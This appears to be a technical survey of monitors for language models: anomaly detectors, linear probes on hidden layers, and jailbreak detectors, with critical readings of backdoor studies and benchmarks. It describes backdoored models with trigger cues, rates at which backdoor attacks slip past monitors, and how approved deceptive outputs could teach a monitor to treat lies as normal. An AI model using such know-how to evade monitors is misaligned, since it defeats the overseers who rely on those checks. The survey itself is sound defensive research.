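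Some researchers train a model to misbehave when its prompt contains a particular cue, so that they know which generations are abnormal. An early example is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, the faulty rule counts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

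The researchers trained a probe at every layer on easy questions with Alice's name. They combined the probes' outputs into a vector with one entry per layer and fitted a Gaussian to the vectors from those questions. Mahalanobis distance then separated hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's, with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. A vector with a few dozen entries is much easier to model than a hidden state with thousands. However, the method needed labels to train the probes and used every layer, so the result provides little evidence about the final layer alone.

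It may also have detected Bob's name, a problem Johnston and colleagues addressed by using 16 names per group. When they applied the Mahalanobis distance directly to hidden states from various layers, the mean AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama-3.1-8B. They also split the questions by whether the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer. The AUROC was 0.828 for Mistral and 0.750 for Llama when it did, and slightly lower, at 0.790 and 0.712, when it didn't.

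The detector therefore responded to the cue or to the method of answering, not to whether the answer was wrong. This could still be useful, because a model that reaches a correct answer by a faulty method may fail on the next question. But an operator who treated each flag as a sign of an error would often be mistaken.

A model's behavior can also change without a detectable change in its states. Llama learned to answer questions about city populations and the sentiment of reviews differently for the two groups of names. The average AUROC across all the detectors tried was only 0.49 on the population task and 0.53 on the sentiment task, compared with 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic tasks.

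Johnston and colleagues compared detector performance with the separation between the two groups' mean states, measured as the squared distance between the means divided by the total variance. No detector worked well when this ratio was below 0.01. Choosing a different detector rarely helped. The results of the Mahalanobis detector and one that compares each state with its nearest neighbors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers.

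Backdoors are a more dangerous kind of cue. An attacker trains a model to behave normally until a trigger phrase appears and then produce harmful output. In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) tested four anomaly detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, on backdoored versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They fitted the detectors to attention patterns and, separately, to last-token states from layer 9 of 32, far from the output. An ensemble flagged a prompt if any of the detectors did.

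The paper reports 96% accuracy for the ensemble, but it counts only harmful cases, so this is a recall. It gives no false positive rates, though its other figures imply a minimum. If a monitor catches every harmful example at a false positive rate of $f$, its AUROC must be at least $1 - f$, so

$$f \geq 1 - \mathrm{AUROC} .$$

On hidden states, the Mahalanobis detector had a recall of 1.00 with both models. Its AUROC was 0.63 with Llama-2 and 0.89 with Llama-3, so it falsely flagged at least about 37% and 11% of safe prompts, respectively. The ensemble on Llama-3's hidden states also had a recall of 1.00, but its AUROC was 0.66, so it falsely flagged at least about 34%. Flagging a prompt whenever any detector flags it raises recall, but it also combines the false alarms of all the detectors.

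Min and colleagues ran a larger test with seven kinds of backdoor, two harmful behaviors and four models. The attacks nearly always worked without the monitor, which cut their average success rate to 0.7% for Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% for Llama-3-8B. The last two figures each exclude one backdoored model that misbehaved even without its trigger. About 77% of attacks on those two excluded models got past the monitor.

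These are strong results, but the average false positive rate was between 12.5% and 15.7%, above the 10% target. Recall at these rates is not comparable with MOOD's recall at a 1% false positive rate.

The researchers also tried a version that used only the change at the third-from-last layer. With Gemma-2-9B, it let through 0.1% of attacks, slightly fewer than the version that used every layer. With Qwen2.5-7B, it let through 14.2%, compared with 0.9% for the full version, and one backdoor succeeded 70% of the time. How well a layer near the output reveals backdoors can therefore depend heavily on the model.

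The strongest signal tended to appear in early layers for most jailbreaks, in middle layers for prompt injections, and in later layers for backdoors. Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The later signal for backdoors suggests that the monitor responds to more than an odd word in the prompt, because an odd word alone would probably show up early, as gibberish suffixes in jailbreaks do.

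### Harmless novelty and the Swahili test

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless conversations, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. With Gemma 2 9B, the guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding the distance raised the false positive rate to 98.4%, even though the threshold still gave a 1% rate on safe English conversations. The combined monitor flagged a larger share of the harmless Swahili conversations than of any kind of unsafe conversation in the benchmark, and it flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code.

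The guard model with perplexity alone flagged far fewer of the Swahili conversations (10.9%), and its average recall was 43.1%, slightly below the 44.8% it had with the distance.

The researchers then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the distance detector's reference data. The false positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. A simple calculation shows how 20 examples could have this large an effect among tens of thousands of reference conversations.

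Suppose there are $n$ reference states and that Swahili shifts every state by the same amount, with a Mahalanobis distance of $D$. In the direction of the shift, the original data have a variance of 1 in Mahalanobis units. Adding $k$ Swahili states raises this variance by about $kD^2/n$, so the squared distance of the shift falls from $D^2$ to roughly

$$\frac{D^2}{1 + kD^2/n} ,$$

which can never exceed $n/k$. With 40,000 reference states, 20 Swahili examples and a $D$ of 100, the squared distance of the shift falls from 10,000 to about 1,670. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so ordinary variation contributes about 3,584 more. The total distance of a typical Swahili state would drop from about 117 to 72, within the usual range of 50 to 100 for these detectors. The numbers in this example are invented, but they show that a few examples can be enough when harmless conversations all differ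 from the reference data in the same way.

The remedy would also make an unsafe Swahili conversation look less unusual, because the wider variance applies to every state in that direction. The unchanged recall doesn't rule this out, because MOOD has no test set of unsafe Swahili conversations. It's also unclear how much the Swahili examples would help with other languages. If the guard model represents all unfamiliar languages with a similar shift, examples from one language might be enough for many, but if each language has its own direction, the operator would need examples of each.

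When nobody anticipated a new kind of conversation, the remedy works only after the first false alarms, because someone has to review the flagged conversations, decide that they are harmless and refit the detector. Suppose 10% of a service's safe conversations are of a new kind that the monitor flags as often as it first flagged Swahili. The overall false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 10.7% and stay there until the operator updated the reference data. If the update worked as well as it did for Swahili, the rate would fall to about 1.7%. A service whose users keep finding new uses for it would need such updates continually.

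Smaller changes than a switch of language can also make harmless input look unusual. Min and colleagues found that a reference set of general instructions did not work for a monitor handling emails or programming questions, so they needed separate reference examples for each. Difficulty can matter too. Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to easy questions, but in practice it would also have to treat honest answers to hard questions as normal. They point out that this could make it difficult to choose a threshold. Their AUROC doesn't measure this problem because it compares hard questions only with other hard questions. Both groups could lie far outside the range of the easy questions, and a threshold based on the easy questions would then flag nearly everything.

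Reviewers may also miss a lie about a function call if they read only the assistant's cheerful final message. If they approved 20 such conversations and added them to the reference data, later lies of the same kind could look normal, just as harmless Swahili did after 20 Swahili examples were added.

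## Trained probes, and whether the final layer is the best one to read

In MOOD, labeled examples of related failures raised recall more than an anomaly detector did. Training a probe on such labels takes little compute, because the probe is a small classifier and the language model stays unchanged. The designer must also choose which layer the probe reads. The final layer is convenient, and probes on it do well on several benchmarks, but most researchers who compared layers found that an earlier one worked better, often by a small margin.

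### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$. The logistic function then turns this score into a probability $q$ that the example is unsafe:

$$s = u^\top h + b, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} .$$

Training searches for the weights $u$ and the constant $b$ that give the lowest average logistic loss over the labeled examples. For one example with label $y$ (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), the loss is

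$$-\left[\,y \log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)\,\right] .$$

With weights (2, −1) and a constant of −0.5, the state (1, 0.5) scores 1, which gives a 0.73 probability that the example is unsafe. The loss is 0.31 if the example is unsafe and 1.31 if it is safe. Designers usually add a penalty for large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights and few examples can fit chance patterns in its training set.

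The decision boundary is the set of states whose score $s$ equals the chosen threshold. It is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in higher dimensions, always perpendicular to $u$. For a threshold probability $t$, the boundary lies where $s = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$, which is 0 at $t = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $t = 0.99$. Changing $t$ therefore shifts the boundary without rotating it.

A probe's probabilities are accurate only if unsafe examples are as common in use as they were in training. If half of the training examples were unsafe but only one generation in 10,000 is unsafe in use, then by Bayes' rule the true odds are the predicted odds divided by 9,999. When the probe predicts 99%, the true probability is about 1%. Setting the threshold by counting false alarms on safe conversations, as with a Mahalanobis detector, is safer.

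In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) train an ordinary linear probe on a single layer. To choose the layer, they compute a linear score at every layer from 500 labeled prompts and keep the layer where it best separates 100 other prompts. The score is the difference between two squared Mahalanobis distances that use the same covariance matrix.

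An F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). With language models of up to 3 billion parameters, the probes often had F1 scores above 0.90 on prompts about finance, regulation and law. On subtle hate speech, which rarely contains telltale words, they scored only in the low to mid 0.70s.

### The final state and the output probabilities

For the final layer, we can work out exactly what information a probe has. Let $h$ be the final hidden state after the final normalization, and let $w_i$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $i$. The log-probability of that token is

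$$\log p_i = w_i^\top h - \log \sum_j e^{w_j^\top h} .$$

The last term is the same for every token, so subtracting the average log-probability over all $V$ tokens removes it:

$$\log p_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j \log p_j = (w_i - \bar w)^\top h ,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average row. Let $W_c$ be the centered unembedding matrix, with rows $w_i - \bar w$, and let $\ell$ be the vector of centered log-probabilities. Then $\ell = W_c h$. If $W_c$ has full column rank, which means that it maps no nonzero vector to zero, we can solve for the state:

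$$h = (W_c^\top W_c)^{-1} W_c^\top \ell .$$

The normalized state and the complete next-token distribution then determine each other, so a monitor gets the same information from either. Every linear probe on this state is also a weighted sum of log-probabilities:

$$u^\top h + b = \sum_i a_i \log p_i + b, \qquad a = W_c (W_c^\top W_c)^{-1} u ,$$

where the weights $a_i$ add up to zero.

For a two-dimensional state (2, 1) and three tokens with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the logits are 2, 1 and 0, and the log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Subtracting the third log-probability from the other two recovers the state (2, 1). A probe with weights (3, −1) scores this state $3 \times 2 - 1 = 5$, and the same score can be computed from the log-probabilities as $3\log p_1 - \log p_2 - 2\log p_3$.

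The centering matters because the softmax cancels any amount added equally to every logit. If the rows were (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), the second coordinate would add the same amount to every logit, so the states (2, 1) and (2, 5) would give identical probabilities even though the uncentered matrix has full column rank.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The vocabulary must have more tokens than the state has dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B easily meets this condition, with 128,256 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, but only a calculation on the actual matrix can confirm full column rank.
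- The logits must be a linear function of the state, apart from a known constant for each token. Gemma 2 squashes its logits into a fixed range before the softmax, so the formula would need a correction.
- The observer needs accurate log-probabilities for at least $d + 1$ suitable tokens. Commercial interfaces usually return only the few most likely tokens, if any, and rounding errors grow in directions to which the logits barely respond.

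A signal with the same information as the output distribution can reveal more than the text does. If a model has a 30% chance of starting a harmful answer and a 70% chance of refusing, the text will usually contain a refusal, but the distribution will still show the 30% chance of a harmful answer.

A guard model's verdict uses only a small part of the information in its final state. A common score is $\log p_{\text{unsafe}} - \log p_{\text{safe}}$, which is a linear probe with a weight of 1 on the "unsafe" token, −1 on the "safe" token and 0 on the rest. The verdict can fail even when other directions in the same state contain the answer.

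In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) found a failure of this kind in guard models that judge agents, which are models that act through software tools. The two versions in each test pair had identical messages and the same final action, but one left out information from the description of the tool the agent used. The verdicts of three guard models distinguished the two versions no better than chance. Scores along a single direction in a middle layer ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. This signal weakened toward the final layer, so part of it was lost before the models produced their verdicts.

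A probe that reads the last state before the final normalization can also use the vector's length, which has almost no effect on the output probabilities. An operator can test whether the length helps by adding it as one extra feature to a probe on normalized states.

Earlier layers can contain much more information that is missing from the output distribution than the final layer does. When a model processes a later token, attention in each block reads the states that entered that block at earlier positions. Attention never reads the state after the last block, so that state affects later text only through the token sampled from it. Information that matters for a later sentence but not for the next token therefore has to be stored in earlier layers and can fade from the last one.

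### Probes on the final layer alone

In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied 11 models and found that scientific topics became easier to separate in deeper layers. They then trained a small neural network on final-layer states to block malicious requests. With this guardrail, models refused substantially more of the malicious requests and prompt injections that had got past both their safety training and external text filters.

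In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) put that guardrail's precision at 96.7% and followed its design. Their probe is a six-layer neural network that reads Llama-3.1-8B's "final hidden state" at the last token of the prompt. They don't specify whether this state comes before or after the final normalization. They give the probe's size as 12.6 million parameters, but the layer sizes they list add up to about 13.9 million.

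| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, plain requests only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

Despite the benchmark's name, the 99.1% comes only from requests without any jailbreak technique, because Khatri and colleagues wanted to classify the intent of a prompt. The other two scores are close to those of WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model with an F1 of 84.4% on BeaverTails and 81.9% on AEGIS 2.0. But the probe had the advantage of training on examples from each benchmark, and WildGuard's scores come from other papers.

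If half of the test prompts were unsafe, these figures would imply a false positive rate of about 15% on BeaverTails, 13% on AEGIS 2.0 and 0.3% on WildJailbreak. Only the WildJailbreak rate would be tolerable in a busy service. The probe is nonlinear, so the results do not establish the paper's conclusion that safety information is linearly separable in hidden states. The paper also tests no other layer.

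*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security lab at the Chinese company Ant Group, compares reading the final layer with reading larger sets of layers, while keeping the rest of the monitor's design fixed. The monitor scores every token for unsafe content and hallucination while a model writes. In the report's main speed test, it slowed the generation of each token by less than 0.5%.

| Task | AUROC, last layer only | AUROC, three layers |
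|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, judged whole | 0.9648 | 0.9677 |
| Unsafe responses, judged during generation | 0.9767 | 0.9823 |
| Hallucinated responses | 0.7750 | 0.7963 |

Using eight layers raised the hallucination score only slightly further, to 0.7988. The *SingProbe Technical Report* suggests that the final layer captures less of the information needed to detect hallucinations. Hallucination detection did gain the most in absolute terms, but three layers cut the remaining error (1 minus the AUROC) by 24% for detecting unsafe responses during generation, compared with 9% for hallucinations and 8% for whole responses.

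This comparison gives the monitor other layers in addition to the last one, which also increases the monitor's parameter count. It shows that the last layer alone is nearly sufficient for these tasks, but it does not show whether a single middle layer would have done better.

### Comparisons of one layer with another

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of layers. Wu and Wei built pairs of statements that differ only in one fact, such as whether a person served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. The training and test statements concerned different kinds of facts, so a probe could not succeed just by learning typical answers to one kind of question. They trained a linear probe on each layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labeled statements. These were base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as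 assistants.

| Model size (parameters) | Best layer | Share of depth | Extra error at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
| 1.5 billion | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| 3 billion | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| 7 billion | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| 14 billion | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| 32 billion | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| 72 billion | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

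The error here is again 1 minus the AUROC. Wu and Wei read the residual stream (the running sum of updates), which would mean they took the last-layer state before the final normalization. If so, the loss of length from that normalization cannot explain the gap.

The last layer's disadvantage shrinks as models grow, but so does the total error. With a million labels, the probe's error was about 0.26 in the smallest model and 0.06 in the largest, and reading the last layer adds roughly 30% to both figures. Doubling a Qwen2.5 model's size multiplies the error of this kind of probe by 0.82, so moving from the last layer to the best one reduces the error slightly more than doubling the model's size does.

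The task is to recognize false statements, not lies. Wu and Wei compared layers only on this task, although they also built datasets on harmful requests, jailbreaks and other safety problems.

Jiao and Anderson compared layers for their monitor, TACIT, which classifies records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. In one typical failure, a user asks an agent to check an invoice and the agent pays it. TACIT passes the complete record through a separate model, Qwen3-4B, and reads that model's states. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes, peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 (61% of depth) and was 79.0 at the last layer.

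That 1.9-point difference is no larger than the margin of error, since the 95% confidence interval for the probe's average test-set score extends 1.9 points in each direction. The difference between layers may be more certain than this interval suggests, because the layers were all tested on the same examples. But the researchers picked the best layer after seeing every layer's score, which slightly inflates its advantage.

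The best layer for predicting wrong answers depends on the subject. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained probes to predict whether Qwen3 models would answer correctly, using only activations from before the models had written anything. The best layer usually lay between the middle and the end of the network, at a median depth of 58% for trivia, 69% for school mathematics and 83% for medical questions.

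Later layers worked better for classifying harmful content in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026), which trained a classifier for each of the 14 kinds of harm in BeaverTails. Each classifier transforms the hidden state and then applies two flat boundaries, so it is somewhat more flexible than a linear probe. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 81.2% at layer 4 to 89.0% at layer 28, the last layer.

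The evidence from the larger Qwen3.5-9B is weaker. In the instruction-tuned version, accuracy peaked at 98.5% at layer 30 of 32 and was 97.2% at the last layer, but the rise with depth was not statistically significant. In the base version, accuracy did not rise with depth. It was 95.6% at layer 4 and 94.2% at the last layer. Uehara and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that instruction tuning moves safety information toward later layers.

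That conclusion rests on noisy curves from one pair of models. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy fell from 94.9% at layer 20 to 91.0% at layer 24, then rose to 96.4% at layer 28. With swings this large, a difference of one or two points between neighboring layers is hard to interpret. In the base model, accuracy was already over 95% at layer 4, which suggests that much of this benchmark is easy, perhaps because harmful examples contain recognizable words.

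### Why the best layer varies

Specialization for next-token prediction could explain a decline in probe accuracy near the final layer. The final state has to distinguish among tens of thousands of possible tokens, so it may encode a property only weakly if that property barely affects the choice. Middle layers can encode such a property strongly because later attention layers may use it.

Hidden states contain some information about later text. The *SingProbe Technical Report* took 500 partial responses that were still safe and had a model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations became unsafe in the group with the lowest monitor scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. The monitor normally reads three layers, so this test does not show how well the last layer alone could predict unsafe continuations.

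Whether the last layer is at a disadvantage should then depend on how closely the task is related to the next token. After a harmful request, an instruction-tuned model begins either a refusal or an answer, and the final state has to encode the probability of each. After a statement about someone's military service, the first word of the reply may be the same whether the statement is true or false. A base model has had little training in refusing, so the harmfulness of a request need not affect its next token much either.

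This would reconcile the results from Uehara and colleagues with those from Wu and Wei, but nobody has tested it directly. A good test would compare the layers of a base model and its instruction-tuned version on both tasks with the same probe. TACIT already shows that later layers are not always better after instruction tuning. Its best layer in Qwen3-4B, a chat model, is at 61% of depth.

If the explanation is right, a final-layer probe on a harmful request may partly detect that the model is about to refuse. Its signal would then be strongest when the model was going to refuse anyway and weakest when a jailbreak has made it comply. Consistent with this, Mishra and colleagues found that monitors caught more harmful prompts at the end of the template, where states cluster by whether the model refuses.

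Further training can also make a property easier to detect without moving it to another layer. Wu and Wei found that probes on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had 60 to 87% of the error of probes on the base versions. They used validation data to choose among five depths, so this result does not show where the improvement occurred.

The last layer might instead contain the same information in a form that a linear probe cannot use, in which case a more flexible probe would close the gap. Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with a small neural network in 13 base models and found an average change in AUROC of −0.001 to −0.004, depending on the network's width. But they tested only the layers that the linear probe already used, so their result does not show what a flexible probe could extract from the last layer.

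A shortage of labels is unlikely to explain why the last layer was much worse in the smallest model. That model's states have 896 coordinates, so 100,000 labeled statements provide more than 100 examples per coordinate.

Changing what the model computes can help more than changing the classifier. Mrykhin and Malykh added a few vectors to the model's input, alongside the question and answer, and trained them together with a linear probe. On trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.762 to 0.856. The vectors act somewhat like an instruction to check the answer, and they bring out information that was hard to read from the original hidden state.

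### When the choice of layer matters

The same difference in AUROC can have very different practical effects depending on the starting AUROC. If safe and unsafe scores follow bell curves of equal width, each AUROC implies a specific recall at a 1% false positive rate. The figures for the truth task are approximate because they combine the layer comparison with errors measured using more labels.

| Task and comparison | AUROC | Implied recall at a 1% false positive rate |
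|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, last layer or three layers | 0.965 or 0.968 | 59% or 61% |
| Unsafe responses during generation, last layer or three layers | 0.977 or 0.982 | 69% or 74% |
| Hallucinations, last layer or three layers | 0.775 or 0.796 | 10% or 12% |
| False statements, smallest Qwen2.5, last layer or best layer | 0.66 or 0.74 | 4% or 8% |
| False statements, largest Qwen2.5, last layer or best layer | 0.92 or 0.94 | 37% or 45% |

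In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the choice of layer changes the AUROC by 0.084 but the implied recall by only 4 percentage points, and the probe is of little use at either layer. In the largest model, the AUROC changes by only 0.018, but the implied recall changes by about 8 points. The choice of layer therefore still matters in large models, even though the AUROC gap is smaller. For judging whole responses, however, the two extra layers gain only about 2 points.

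An operator also needs enough examples to identify the better layer. With 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples, as in Ermellino and colleagues' validation sets, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, compared with about 0.003 for 5,000 of each. Testing all layers on the same examples makes the estimated differences between them somewhat more precise, but 100 examples are still too few to choose reliably between layers whose AUROCs differ by 0.02.

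When the monitor reads the states of the model that is writing, a middle layer takes no more computation to read than the last one, so an operator with access to all the states and a large validation set has little reason to default to the last. If the monitor runs a separate model, reading a middle layer can reduce computation. TACIT could drop the 14 layers above layer 22 and avoid about 39% of its model's computation.

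The final layer may still be easier to access than earlier ones. Some software returns only the last hidden state, and an observer with complete log-probabilities can reconstruct the normalized version of that state without seeing any hidden states. In those cases, a final-layer probe is a reasonable choice for detecting harmful requests and responses, but a weaker one for detecting factual errors.

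Combining several layers may help more than finding the best single one. A version of TACIT that selects useful coordinates from every layer scored 86.2 on the test set, compared with 80.7 for the simple probe. When limited to layers up to 22, it scored 85.3, so the later layers added less than a point.

More layers also mean more weights to train. Wu and Wei compared their last-token probe with one that reads every layer at every token. With 32 labels, the larger probe's AUROC was lower at every model size, by up to 0.28. With a million labels, it was 0.08 higher in the smallest model but less than 0.005 higher in the two largest. A team with a few hundred labels is therefore better off reading a single layer at a single token.

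All these choices matter less than whether the training data resemble the data the probe will be used on. When Jiao and Anderson trained the simple probe on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, its average macro-F1 was 62.6, about 18 points lower than when they trained it on examples from all six. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two question sets and tested them on a third, and the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57. The layer that works best on familiar data may not work best on unfamiliar data, so an operator should compare layers on examples from a source that wasn't used to train the probe.

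## Whether jailbreak detectors respond to harm or to wording

Probes lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that they learn something besides harm. A jailbreak detector can do well on a benchmark by recognizing harmful intent, but also by recognizing a topic, a typical prompt length or the style of one dataset. Many published tests can't show which of these a detector relies on, and in several that can, the detector's score depends partly on the wording.

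### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and compliance

Asking a chatbot to write a phishing email is harmful, but it is a jailbreak only if the user also tries to get around the model's refusal, for instance with a role-play in which the assistant has no rules. Many jailbreaks fail, so the model may still not write the email.

Harmless prompts can look dangerous too. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such prompts "pseudo-malicious" and gives the example "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?"

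| Example | Harmful request | Tries to defeat refusal | Model complies with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a phishing email, refused | Yes | No | No |
| Same request in a role-play, refused | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same request in a role-play, answered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request for a cake recipe in the same role-play | No | Yes | No |
| Question about Harry Potter's criminal history | No | No | No |

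Researchers often build a "jailbreak detection" dataset from plain harmful requests and ordinary chat. The two groups then differ in topic, and often in length and style. None of the requests is written to get around a refusal, and the labels don't record whether the model complied. A high AUROC on such a dataset shows only that the detector can tell the two sources apart.

Even a test with lookalike prompts can be too easy if some of the detector's reference prompts come from the same source. Zhang and colleagues' detector, MTK, finds a prompt's nearest harmless reference prompts at each layer, records how they rank among all the reference prompts, and flags unusual sequences of ranks. With Llama-2-7B, it caught 95% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts and 2% on pseudo-malicious ones. The lower rate on the harder prompts is surprising, but Tehabsim, Al-Housani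 and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, report that the released detector's harmless references include 200 prompts from OR-Bench, the dataset that also supplied the pseudo-malicious test prompts.

### Probes that recognize the dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a probe's performance improves when its training data includes the dataset it is tested on. The study used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. Most of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe could often predict the label by identifying the dataset.

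Fomin trained a linear probe on the state after the last block of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the last token of the user's message. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. In three other models, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.17. Using the best earlier layer raised accuracy on the omitted datasets only from 81.8% to 82.3%, so the choice of the final layer did not cause the drop. A Mahalanobis detector was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the probe.

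The probe's results varied widely across datasets. It caught 98.9% of one set of prompt injections but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It falsely flagged 17.4% of a set of company emails but only 0.4% of Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions.

A second classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy, using the same final-layer states. Fomin then removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. The probe's accuracy on omitted datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one injection dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. If the 16 directions had carried only shortcuts, the probe should have generalized better without them. They apparently also carry information about harm, so an operator can't simply remove them.

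An easier check is to test whether a harm probe can separate two collections of harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran this check on two probes. The early-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but it separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, so it was mostly detecting topic. The middle-layer probe was much better at separating harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.933, but it still separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.792.

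### Entropy trends and harmless lookalikes

The choice of harmless prompts can even reverse a result, as it did in *What Intermediate Layers Know*. The method in this study multiplies the hidden state at each token position by the unembedding matrix, even at layers well before the last. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a provisional probability $p_v$ for each possible next token $v$. The entropy

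$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

measures how uncertain that prediction is. Each layer yields one entropy per token, and the method scores how entropy changes from the start of the prompt to the end.

One score, Kendall's tau, is the share of all pairs of positions in which the later entropy is higher minus the share in which it is lower. For entropies of 5, 3, 4 and 1, one pair rises and five fall, so tau is $(1-5)/6$, or −0.67. The monotonicity score is the share of steps between neighboring tokens that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. In the same example, two of the three steps go down, so the score for a downward trend is 0.67.

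The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b at eight depths. They paired three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with two sets of harmless prompts (UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak), and averaged the AUROC over the six pairings. They then replaced the harmless prompts with JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful requests.

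| Score and test | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, about 69% of depth | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Tau, about 69% of depth | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Tau, final layer | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.458 |
| Monotonicity, harmless lookalikes | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
| Tau, harmless lookalikes | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.320 |

The paper concludes that the signal is strongest in the middle of the network and weaker at the final layer. For tau, the decline was large in Gemma, moderate in Llama and negligible in Qwen. But at 97% of depth, simple average entropy had an AUROC of 0.912 in Llama and 0.919 in Qwen, higher than tau reached at any depth in either model. In Gemma, it was only 0.638. So the study does not show that uncertainty near the output is generally less informative.

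With the harmless lookalikes, tau did worse than chance in all three models. In Llama, where the AUROC was 0.351, the harmless prompt in a random harmful-harmless pair scored as more suspicious about 65% of the time. Overlap between the two kinds of prompt, which is the researchers' explanation, cannot account for this, because complete overlap would give 0.5. Doubtful labels cannot explain it either. One prompt labeled harmless is a request for an email asking for a user's login credentials, but even if all the lookalikes were as harmful as the other set, an unbiased measure of harm would still give about 0.5. The lookalikes must have more of whatever tau measures, so tau does not measure harm. Reversing the score would not help, because it would then fail on ordinary chat.

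Prompt length is one possible explanation. Suppose entropy falls over the first five tokens of every prompt and then fluctuates at a lower level without a trend. Tau would be about −0.78 for a 10-token prompt and −0.05 for a 200-token prompt, regardless of content. The four lookalikes printed in the paper are all single sentences, with taus between −0.64 and −0.69. The researchers leave a comparison with prompt length to future work.

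Results from the earliest layers also point to wording. In Llama, monotonicity already had an AUROC of 0.931 at layer 4 of 32, and the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 at layer 0. These layers come after very little processing, so they probably don't yet represent the user's intent.

The study does not check whether any prompt succeeded, and its harmful sets are plain requests rather than attempts to get around a refusal. Two of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b, are base versions without the training that teaches a model to refuse. The 0.941 figure therefore measures how well a score separates harmful requests from two specific collections of harmless prompts, not how well it detects jailbreaks.

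### The same request inside a jailbreak

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tests whether probes still detect a harmful request when only the wording around it changes. The probes read the hidden state at the last prompt token and were trained on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, but no jailbreaks. Doda tested them on new harmful requests, first plain and then wrapped in jailbreak templates, and measured false positives on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

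| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, plain requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Recall, wrapped requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| False positive rate, XSTest | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

At the same threshold, the probes missed many harmful requests and flagged many harmless questions, so moving the threshold would not fix both problems. Larger probes did not reliably help. Making the probe 16 times as wide raised recall on wrapped requests to 78.0% for Llama but lowered it to 55.7% for OLMo3.

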